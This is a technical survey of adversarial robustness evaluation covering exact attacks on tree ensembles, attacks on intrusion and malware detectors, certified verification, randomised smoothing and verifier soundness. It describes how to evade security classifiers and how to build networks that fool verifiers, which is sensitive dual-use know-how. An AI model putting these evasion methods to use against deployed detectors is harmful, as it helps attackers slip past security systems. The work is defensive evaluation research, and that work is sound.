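A tree ensemble is flat, but an attacker who has its thresholds can do better than guess. Consider three one-split trees that vote on an input with two features. Tree A votes +1 if x₁ ≥ 0.50, tree B if x₁ ≥ 0.68 and tree C if x₂ ≥ 0.60, and each votes −1 otherwise. The input (0.45, 0.40) scores −3, and the label flips when the score is positive, so at least two trees must change their votes. B can't change without A, because any x₁ above 0.68 is also above 0.50. That leaves three options:

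| Trees that change | Cheapest input | L-infinity | L1 | Features changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | (0.68, 0.40) | 0.23 | 0.23 | 1 |
| A and C | (0.50, 0.60) | 0.20 | 0.25 | 2 |
| A, B and C | (0.68, 0.60) | 0.23 | 0.43 | 2 |

The best attack depends on the norm, and in each case the answer is exact.

Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, turned this reasoning into a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. One 0-or-1 variable records the outcome of each threshold test, and another variable marks each leaf as active or not. The constraints keep tests on the same feature consistent, allow exactly one active leaf per tree, tie each leaf to the tests on its path, and require the values of the active leaves to add up to a score that gives the wrong label. The solver minimises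 the distance, which is a weighted sum of the test variables. If it finds that no solution exists, then no adversarial example exists within the constraints (*Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, 2019), a conclusion that a failed PGD run cannot establish.

Kantchelian and colleagues tried the method on 100 MNIST images, with classifiers that told 2s from 6s. Their boosted trees and random forest had test errors of 0.25% and 0.20%, as low as any model in the comparison, yet they were the easiest to fool under every norm. The comparison with the neural network is a little unfair, because that network was attacked only with gradient descent, which can miss the smallest perturbation. But an ensemble of linear classifiers attacked with exact search was about as robust as the neural network, so the trees' weakness was probably real.

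That result undercuts a common argument for using trees in security systems. *SHIELD-IDS* (2026), which describes an intrusion detector, adds XGBoost and a similar model to its ensemble partly because gradient-based attack directions against trees are "largely uninformative". This is gradient masking, which makes gradient-based attacks useless but doesn't affect whether small changes to an input can cause a misclassification.

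*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (November 2026), a study of network intrusion detectors, first attacked tree ensembles with SimBA, which changes one feature at a time and keeps the changes that help. At ε = 0.5, the random forest still detected 99.8% of the altered attack traffic and XGBoost detected 99.3%. Because this search can miss changes that work only in combination, the study then used an integer program. It found 55 confirmed evasions across all runs and left 49 cases undecided, either because time ran out or because the solver's answer did not fool the real model. The trees were robust within the permitted changes, more so than the researchers had expected.

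Exact search can be very slow. Kantchelian and colleagues prove that even finding any input with a given label is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. They hardened a boosted model by adding more than 11 million adversarial examples during training, each with at most 28 altered pixels. The solver was still searching after a day on that model. The hardened model had become harder to fool by changing a few pixels, but easier to fool when the size of the change was measured by L1, L2 or L-infinity distance.

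Later methods give up some exactness for speed. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) describes a search that starts from an input that already fools the model and changes the active leaf of one tree at a time, as long as the label stays wrong and the distance falls. In the three-tree example under L-infinity, a search that starts with all three votes changed can restore B's vote and find the optimum of 0.20, but one that starts with only A and B changed gets stuck at 0.23 because no change to a single tree improves on it.

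On MNIST boosted trees, with 200 trees for each of the ten digits, Zhang and colleagues compared the attacks with the exact answer:

| Attack | L-infinity perturbation, relative to the optimum | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| Integer program | 1 | 375 |
| Zhang and colleagues' leaf search | 2.07 | 0.237 |
| Cube, a random search | 4 | 4.42 |
| HopSkipJump | 8.36 | 1.8 |
| SignOPT, another label-only attack | 13.93 | 3.7 |

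So HopSkipJump does work on trees, but a robustness estimate based on it can be eight times too generous.

Another approach represents the ensemble as a graph. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (2019) draws one node per leaf and joins two leaves from different trees if some input reaches both. In the example, A's lower leaf and B's upper leaf are not joined. A set of mutually joined leaves, one from each tree, corresponds to an output that the ensemble can produce. Checking every set is slow, so the method merges trees in groups and computes what *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (2020) describes as an upper bound on the ensemble's output near the input. If an output at that bound wouldn't change the label, the input is safe.

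An evaluator who attacks thousands of inputs can also use the early attacks to speed up later ones. *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (2024) restricts the search to the features that attacks on the same model tend to change. On a random forest for forest-cover data, this cut Kantchelian and colleagues' search from 5.6 hours to 13 minutes, but it missed 10.7% of the adversarial examples. Running the full search whenever the restricted one failed took 51 minutes. On six of the ten datasets, the full search had not finished after six hours.

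Attack libraries written for PyTorch networks mostly can't load models without a usable gradient. *secml* (Melis, Demontis and colleagues, 2019) describes a library that covers random forests and support vector machines as well as PyTorch networks. The library keeps the attack's objective separate from the solver, so an evaluator can replace a gradient-based solver with a gradient-free one without changing anything else.

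### Feature vectors that match no real object

A pixel can take any value in its range regardless of its neighbours, but columns in a table may constrain one another. Suppose a network record stores its protocol in three columns, with (1, 0, 0) for TCP and (0, 1, 0) for UDP. An attack with ε = 0.6 might change a TCP record to (0.4, 0.6, 0), which describes no protocol. Rounding gives UDP, but it changes two columns by 1.0 each, which exceeds the budget. For such columns, it makes more sense to limit the number of changes than their size.

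Program files add a further problem, because the classifier receives numbers computed from the file rather than the file itself. Those numbers may include how often each byte value occurs, the file's size and a hash of the functions it imports. An attacker can easily choose a new vector of these numbers, but there may be no file that produces it, or the file that does may no longer run. A vector that passes every check on the columns may therefore still not match any file the attacker could send.

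Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, measured how much this matters in a November 2026 study. They trained CatBoost, another boosted-tree model, to detect network intrusions from two numerical and two categorical features, and attacked it with 1,000 records. In the constrained versions, they rounded the categories back to valid values after the attack had finished. The share of records whose predicted label changed was:

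| Untargeted attack | Unconstrained | Constrained | Seconds, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | 0% | 0% | 2 |
| Boundary Attack | 68.8% | 9.4% | 422 |
| HopSkipJump | 81.8% | 42.9% | 196 |
| A2PM, designed for tables | – | 89.2% | 0.2 |

Unconstrained HopSkipJump put values as high as 247,739 into columns that can hold only 0 or 1. Silva and colleagues give such results less weight the farther they are from the original record, which lowers the 81.8% to 0.12%. The 0.12% is a penalised score, not the share of records that had a realistic adversarial version.

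The constrained result of 42.9% is closer to what an attacker could do, but it is also too low, because rounding after the attack can undo a success that a search among valid records would have kept. A2PM, which uses the distribution of real records to choose its changes, cut the model's accuracy from 99.3% to 11.3%, so the model was more fragile than even the results with impossible records indicated.

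Silva and colleagues also combine the attack results into a score out of 100. The model scores 65 ("robust") when they average over the constrained methods, but 13 ("not robust") when they use only the most effective method for each goal. ZOO's failure, which was inevitable on a tree, raises the average, so 13 is the score to use.

Their definition of a realistic record is loose. The distance limit is about 4, and switching one category for another counts as 2, so an attack may replace both the protocol and the connection state and stay within the limit. The typical HopSkipJump result replaced both. Checking the columns can't establish whether an intrusion still works after such a switch, because that depends on how networks behave. In an integer program, the evaluator can at least include the known rules from the start. Kantchelian and colleagues show that one extra equation is enough to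 keep exactly one category active.

### A malware defence tested with gradients and with queries

Query attacks are also a standard way to check for gradient masking, and a 2025 paper shows how easily evaluators can misread the result. Chaudhary and Doppalpudi (2025), in *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense*, protect a neural network that classifies Windows programs from 2,381 features. The defence runs the network ten times with random dropout to estimate its uncertainty. When uncertainty is high, it rounds the features more coarsely and gives more weight to a second classifier. The attacks succeeded at these rates:

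| Attack | Undefended network | Defended network | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.3 | 68.4% | 31.2% | – |
| PGD, 20 steps, ε = 0.1 | 71.6% | 35.2% | – |
| Carlini-Wagner | 72.6% | 37.2% | – |
| Auto-PGD | 69.3% | 31.2% | – |
| BPDA with EOT | not reported | 31.5% | 38 |
| Square Attack | not reported | 24.3% | 2,847 |
| HopSkipJump | not reported | 18.7% | 1,923 |

Chaudhary and Doppalpudi argue that such consistent results indicate "genuine robustness rather than gradient masking". The reasoning is that masked gradients would weaken the gradient attacks but not the query attacks, so the query attacks should have done better.

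If a query attack beats the gradient attacks, the gradients are misleading, but if it does worse, either the gradients are sound or the query attack is weak too. Here there are good reasons to suspect that the query attacks are weak. HopSkipJump had at most 3,000 queries per file, while a single central-difference gradient over 2,381 features would take 4,762. The defence's random dropout also makes the decision boundary move, which is known to disrupt HopSkipJump's binary search, and adds noise to the scores that Square Attack compares. Dropout could therefore be weakening both the gradient attacks and the query attacks. Without results for the query attacks on the undefended network, it is also impossible to tell whether the defence reduced their success at all.

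The gradient results are also open to doubt. BPDA with EOT accounts for the defence, yet it did worse than plain PGD and Carlini-Wagner, which suggests that it used its extra information poorly, as PGD did against DRIFT. It averaged 38 queries and stopped at 50.

The attacks should have succeeded almost every time against the undefended network, but none had a success rate above 75%. This is especially odd for Carlini-Wagner, which has no fixed budget and searches for the smallest change that works. Limits on which features may change could explain part of the shortfall. Pintor and colleagues recommend running an attack with no budget limit, which would show whether the attacks were faulty.

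The similarity of the rates is also less meaningful because FGSM and PGD used different budgets. The attacks may have succeeded on different files, so the share of files on which at least one attack succeeds could be much higher than any single rate.

The results show that at least 37% of the attempts can get past the defence, but they don't establish whether it masks gradients. A more informative test would run Square Attack and HopSkipJump on both versions of the network, using tens of thousands of queries and averaging several repeated answers at each point. It would also transfer adversarial examples from the undefended network and count a file as evading detection if any attack succeeded on it.

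## How far can an attack's result be from the truth?

An attack gives an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and certified accuracy gives a lower one. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model labels correctly and for which someone has proved that no permitted change alters the label. For the same model, inputs, norm and budget:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

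Suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 images, proves that the model is robust on 450 of them, and finds that it mislabels 300 under attack, including those it already got wrong without one. The true robust accuracy is then between 45% and 70%. The other 250 images are undecided, because the attack found no adversarial example and the proof method could not rule one out. If a stronger attack then succeeded on 50 of these and a tighter proof certified another 100, the range would narrow to between 55% and 65%.

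A program that looks for such proofs is called a verifier. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) distinguishes two kinds. A complete verifier, given enough time, finds either a proof or an adversarial example for every input. An incomplete verifier proves robustness for some of the robust inputs and gives no answer for the rest.

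### Interval bounds through a small ReLU layer

The simplest proof method, interval bound propagation, computes a lower and an upper limit for every unit in the network. Consider a network with two inputs and two hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1.1)

m = h₁ − 2h₂ + 0.1

The label is correct when the margin m is positive. At the input (0.6, 0.4), m is 0.3. With an L-infinity budget of 0.1, the limits are:

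| Quantity | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| x₂ | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| x₁ − x₂ | 0 | 0.4 |
| x₁ + x₂ − 1.1 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| h₁ | 0 | 0.4 |
| h₂ | 0 | 0.1 |
| m | −0.1 | 0.5 |

The lower limit of m is negative, so the method can't certify this input. But m never falls below 0.1 within the budget. The limit is too low because it combines h₁ = 0, which requires the input (0.5, 0.5), with h₂ = 0.1, which requires (0.7, 0.5). Intervals certify this input for budgets below 0.083, although the label holds for all budgets below 0.125.

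In PyTorch, the method takes a few lines:

```python
def interval_linear(layer, low, high):
    mid = layer((low + high) / 2)
    radius = ((high - low) / 2) @ layer.weight.abs().T
    return mid - radius, mid + radius

def interval_relu(low, high):
    return low.clamp(min=0), high.clamp(min=0)
```

### Splitting the problem into cases

The first hidden unit is stable, because its input is never negative and the ReLU passes it on unchanged. The second is unstable, because its input can have either sign. A verifier can treat the two signs separately:

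- If x₁ + x₂ is at most 1.1, then h₂ = 0 and m = x₁ − x₂ + 0.1, which is at least 0.1.
- Otherwise, m = 2.3 − x₁ − 3x₂, which is at least 2.3 − 0.7 − 1.5 = 0.1.

The margin is positive in both cases, so the input is certified. The proof works because it expresses m in terms of the inputs, so x₁ can't take two different values at once. Linear bound propagation does the same for large networks by placing a straight line above and below each unstable ReLU. If the bounds are too loose, branch and bound splits a unit or an input range and computes them again. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that α,β-CROWN, a verifier that combines these methods on a graphics card, took first place.

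With k unstable units, there can be 2ᵏ cases. Tjeng and colleagues instead gave each unstable unit a 0-or-1 variable in an integer program, much as Kantchelian and colleagues did for tree ensembles. They found that solving time depends more on the number of unstable units than on network size. Two of their MNIST networks each had 4,804 ReLUs. The one trained to be easy to verify averaged 121 unstable units and took 3.5 seconds per image. The adversarially trained one averaged 546 and took 136 seconds.

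### Certifying a smoothed classifier

Randomised smoothing certifies a different classifier, built from the original network. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel and returns the class that the network predicts most often. A small shift of the image changes the distribution of noisy images only slightly, so a class with a large majority keeps it for some distance. If that class has a probability of at least p_lower, the prediction can't change within an L2 distance of

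R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p_lower)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.25, a p_lower of 0.9 gives a radius of 0.32, and 0.99 gives 0.58. Below 0.5 there is no certificate and the classifier abstains.

An evaluator must estimate the probability from samples, so the certificate holds only with a stated confidence. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses 100 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 image to choose the class and 10,000 more to calculate p_lower, with an error probability of 0.001. An evaluator should therefore expect at most about one false certificate per 1,000 images.

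The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 10,000 agree, p_lower is only 0.9993, which gives a radius of 0.80. With 1,000 copies the limit is 0.62.

Smoothing needs only the network's predictions, so it works on networks that are far too large for exact verification. On ImageNet, *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports that methods using diffusion models still had the highest certified accuracy, although its own method was 9 to 12 times faster. The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier and not to the network without the noise, so an attack on that network gives no upper bound for the smoothed classifier.

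### Attacks compared with exact answers

The two-unit network also shows how an attack can miss an adversarial example. At a budget of 0.15, there is one at (0.75, 0.55), where the margin is −0.1. FGSM instead moves to (0.45, 0.55), where the margin is 0.1. PGD without a random start also stops at a margin of 0.1, because both hidden units are off there and the gradient is zero. With a random start, PGD reaches the adversarial example only about 22% of the time.

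Tjeng and colleagues measured how often this happens on real networks by running PGD and their complete verifier on the same test sets. Converted to robust accuracy, some of their results were:

| Network | Budget | Under PGD | True value | PGD too high by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional | 0.1 | 95.89% | 95.62% | 0.27 points |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 0.2 | 90.46% | 89.32% | 1.14 points |
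| MNIST, small convolutional | 0.3 | 77.30% | 74.21% | 3.09 points |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 0.4 | 60.78% | 51.02% | 9.76 points |
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 0.1 | 90.97% | 90.26% | 0.71 points |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 2/255 | 51.77% | 49.80–50.16% | 1.6–2.0 points |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 8/255 | 23.48% | 22.40–22.71% | 0.8–1.1 points |

The ranges reflect images on which the verifier ran out of time. PGD's result was usually within two points of the truth, but on one network it was almost ten points too high. The error grows with the budget across the four small MNIST networks, but each network was trained for its own budget, so the larger budget may not be the only reason. PGD was most likely to miss an adversarial example when the nearest one was close to the edge of the budget.

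*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) describes an MNIST image of an eight on which PGD failed to fool a network, but an exact solver found a permitted change that made the network classify it as a two. The adversarial example was in a corner of the allowed region. PGD's steps were too large, so it kept bouncing between the edges without reaching the corner.

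Better attacks can remove much of the error. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) corrected several faults in PGD, including losses that had fallen to zero and problems at the corners of ReLUs. These corrections changed accuracy under attack by 0.58 to 1.61 points and, in the best cases, left it within 0.46 points of the proven lower bound.

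Even a modest error in an attack's result can change which model looks better. *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) examines networks that restrict their internal values to two levels. Training with stronger perturbations raised the accuracy that the verifier could prove, but sometimes lowered accuracy under PGD. PGD may be unusually weak here because these networks have no useful gradient of their own.

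Incomplete proofs can be much further from the truth than attacks. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) compares the largest budget that linear bounds could certify with the smallest perturbation that PGD found. On ten MNIST images per network, the certified budget was 1.5 to 5 times smaller. Tjeng and colleagues' exact results suggest that loose proofs cause most of this gap, because on their small networks the best certified L-infinity budget was less than half the true one.

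### The gap on larger networks in 2026

For the 2026 competition, Kaulen contributed six image classifiers that he had trained to be easy to verify. α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network. Adding the timeouts to the certified accuracy gives an upper bound:

| Dataset and budget | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
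| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 32.36% |

At 8/255, the true values are known to within 1.4 points. At 2/255, the wide network has lower certified accuracy but could still be more robust, because many of its images are undecided.

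The competition also included a simple baseline, SuperSimple, that looks for adversarial examples with PGD alone. Its results can be compared with those of the best full verifier on each set of problems:

| Problems | Adversarial examples found by PGD baseline | Found by best full verifier |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 networks | 33 | 33 |
| TinyImageNet network | 35 | 39 |
| Kaulen's six networks, 60 selected problems | 11 | 11 |
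| Sentence classifiers | 662 | 662 |
| SoundnessBench | 0 | 45 |

PGD found nearly everything the verifiers found, except on SoundnessBench, whose networks were built to hide adversarial examples from it. Ordinary training doesn't usually produce such networks, but a defence that masks gradients may have a similar effect. The best verifiers settled all 1,080 problems on the sentence classifiers, so PGD missed nothing there. In the first three rows, some problems remained undecided, and every tool may have missed adversarial examples among them. α,β-CROWN left 40 of 200 problems undecided on the CIFAR-100 networks. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed these problems, had already removed those that a simpler method could prove, so the undecided share doesn't apply to ordinary test images.

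For the most robust networks on RobustBench, the gap is much wider. The top CIFAR-10 network has 73.71% accuracy under attack at 8/255, while a network trained with the method from *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) has a certified accuracy of 35.84%. Because these are different networks, the 38-point difference doesn't measure the error of either method. Large adversarially trained networks usually have too many unstable units for a verifier to compute a useful lower bound, so their true robust accuracy could be close to the accuracy under attack or well below it.

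### The price of a provable network

Exact verification is NP-hard, so some problems will probably always take too long. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) spent 1,311 hours verifying CIFAR-10 networks trained with one method at 2/255. Cutting the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image reduced this to 208 hours and left their comparison of methods unchanged.

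A network's size matters less when the permitted changes are small. In the competition, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, an ImageNet network with 138 million parameters. Some of those properties allowed only one pixel to change.

Certified training makes proofs easier by minimising an upper bound on the worst loss within the budget, instead of the loss an attack finds. This keeps the bounds tight but lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The network with 35.84% certified accuracy labels only 53.69% of them correctly, compared with 93.68% for the RobustBench leader. Certified accuracy at 8/255 has also improved slowly. Interval bound propagation, a training method from 2018, reaches 35.28% when well tuned.

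Kaulen and colleagues also found that these methods are commonly tuned on the test set. When they tuned on separate images instead, the results were always worse. The proofs remain valid for the images tested, but the published percentages are too optimistic for new images.

### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

Most verifiers prove facts about a network that computes with real numbers, but the deployed network rounds after each operation. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 0 if the computer adds first and 1 if it subtracts first. The order of these operations can vary with the hardware and software.

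Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect such differences and switch to wrong labels in a chosen environment. These networks fooled every verifier they tested. This attack requires control over how the network is built, but *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) also describes a way to leave the network unaltered and search for inputs that contradict the results of complete verifiers. For an honestly trained network, rounding should matter mainly when the worst-case margin is almost zero. Integer arithmetic with known rounding errors would avoid much of the problem. The interval code above doesn't round its limits outwards, so its results aren't strict proofs either.

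Verifiers can also have bugs. ACT, one of the competition's tools, reported proofs for all 200 problems on two small vision transformers, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. ACT may be better on these networks, but ten of its results elsewhere were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. The transformer problems are a poor test for false proofs, because their designers had removed most images with known adversarial examples.

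A robustness formula is reliable only if its assumptions hold. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) proves that if a network stretches distances near an input by at most a factor L, and the classifier after it tolerates changes of size ε, the whole model tolerates changes of size ε/L. The training method enforces the limit on L only at randomly sampled points, so the paper correctly describes the resulting robustness as empirical rather than certified.

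### Certificates for one kind of change

A certificate covers only the norm and budget in its statement. On a CIFAR-10 image, a certified L2 radius of 0.25 guarantees safety only against L-infinity changes of up to 0.25/√3,072, or about 1.15/255. Covering 8/255 would take an L2 radius of 1.74, more than twice the 0.80 limit in the smoothing example.

The gap between certified and empirical accuracy is also hard to interpret when the two are measured under different norms. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) plots certified L2 accuracy beside accuracy under an L-infinity attack, so the gap between the curves depends on the two threat models as well as on how loose the proof is.

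Proofs can cover other changes if someone can describe them mathematically. In one set of competition problems, a camera moves while photographing an indoor scene. The best tools proved 93 of the 100 properties and found counterexamples for six, but the movements were tiny, such as a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre.
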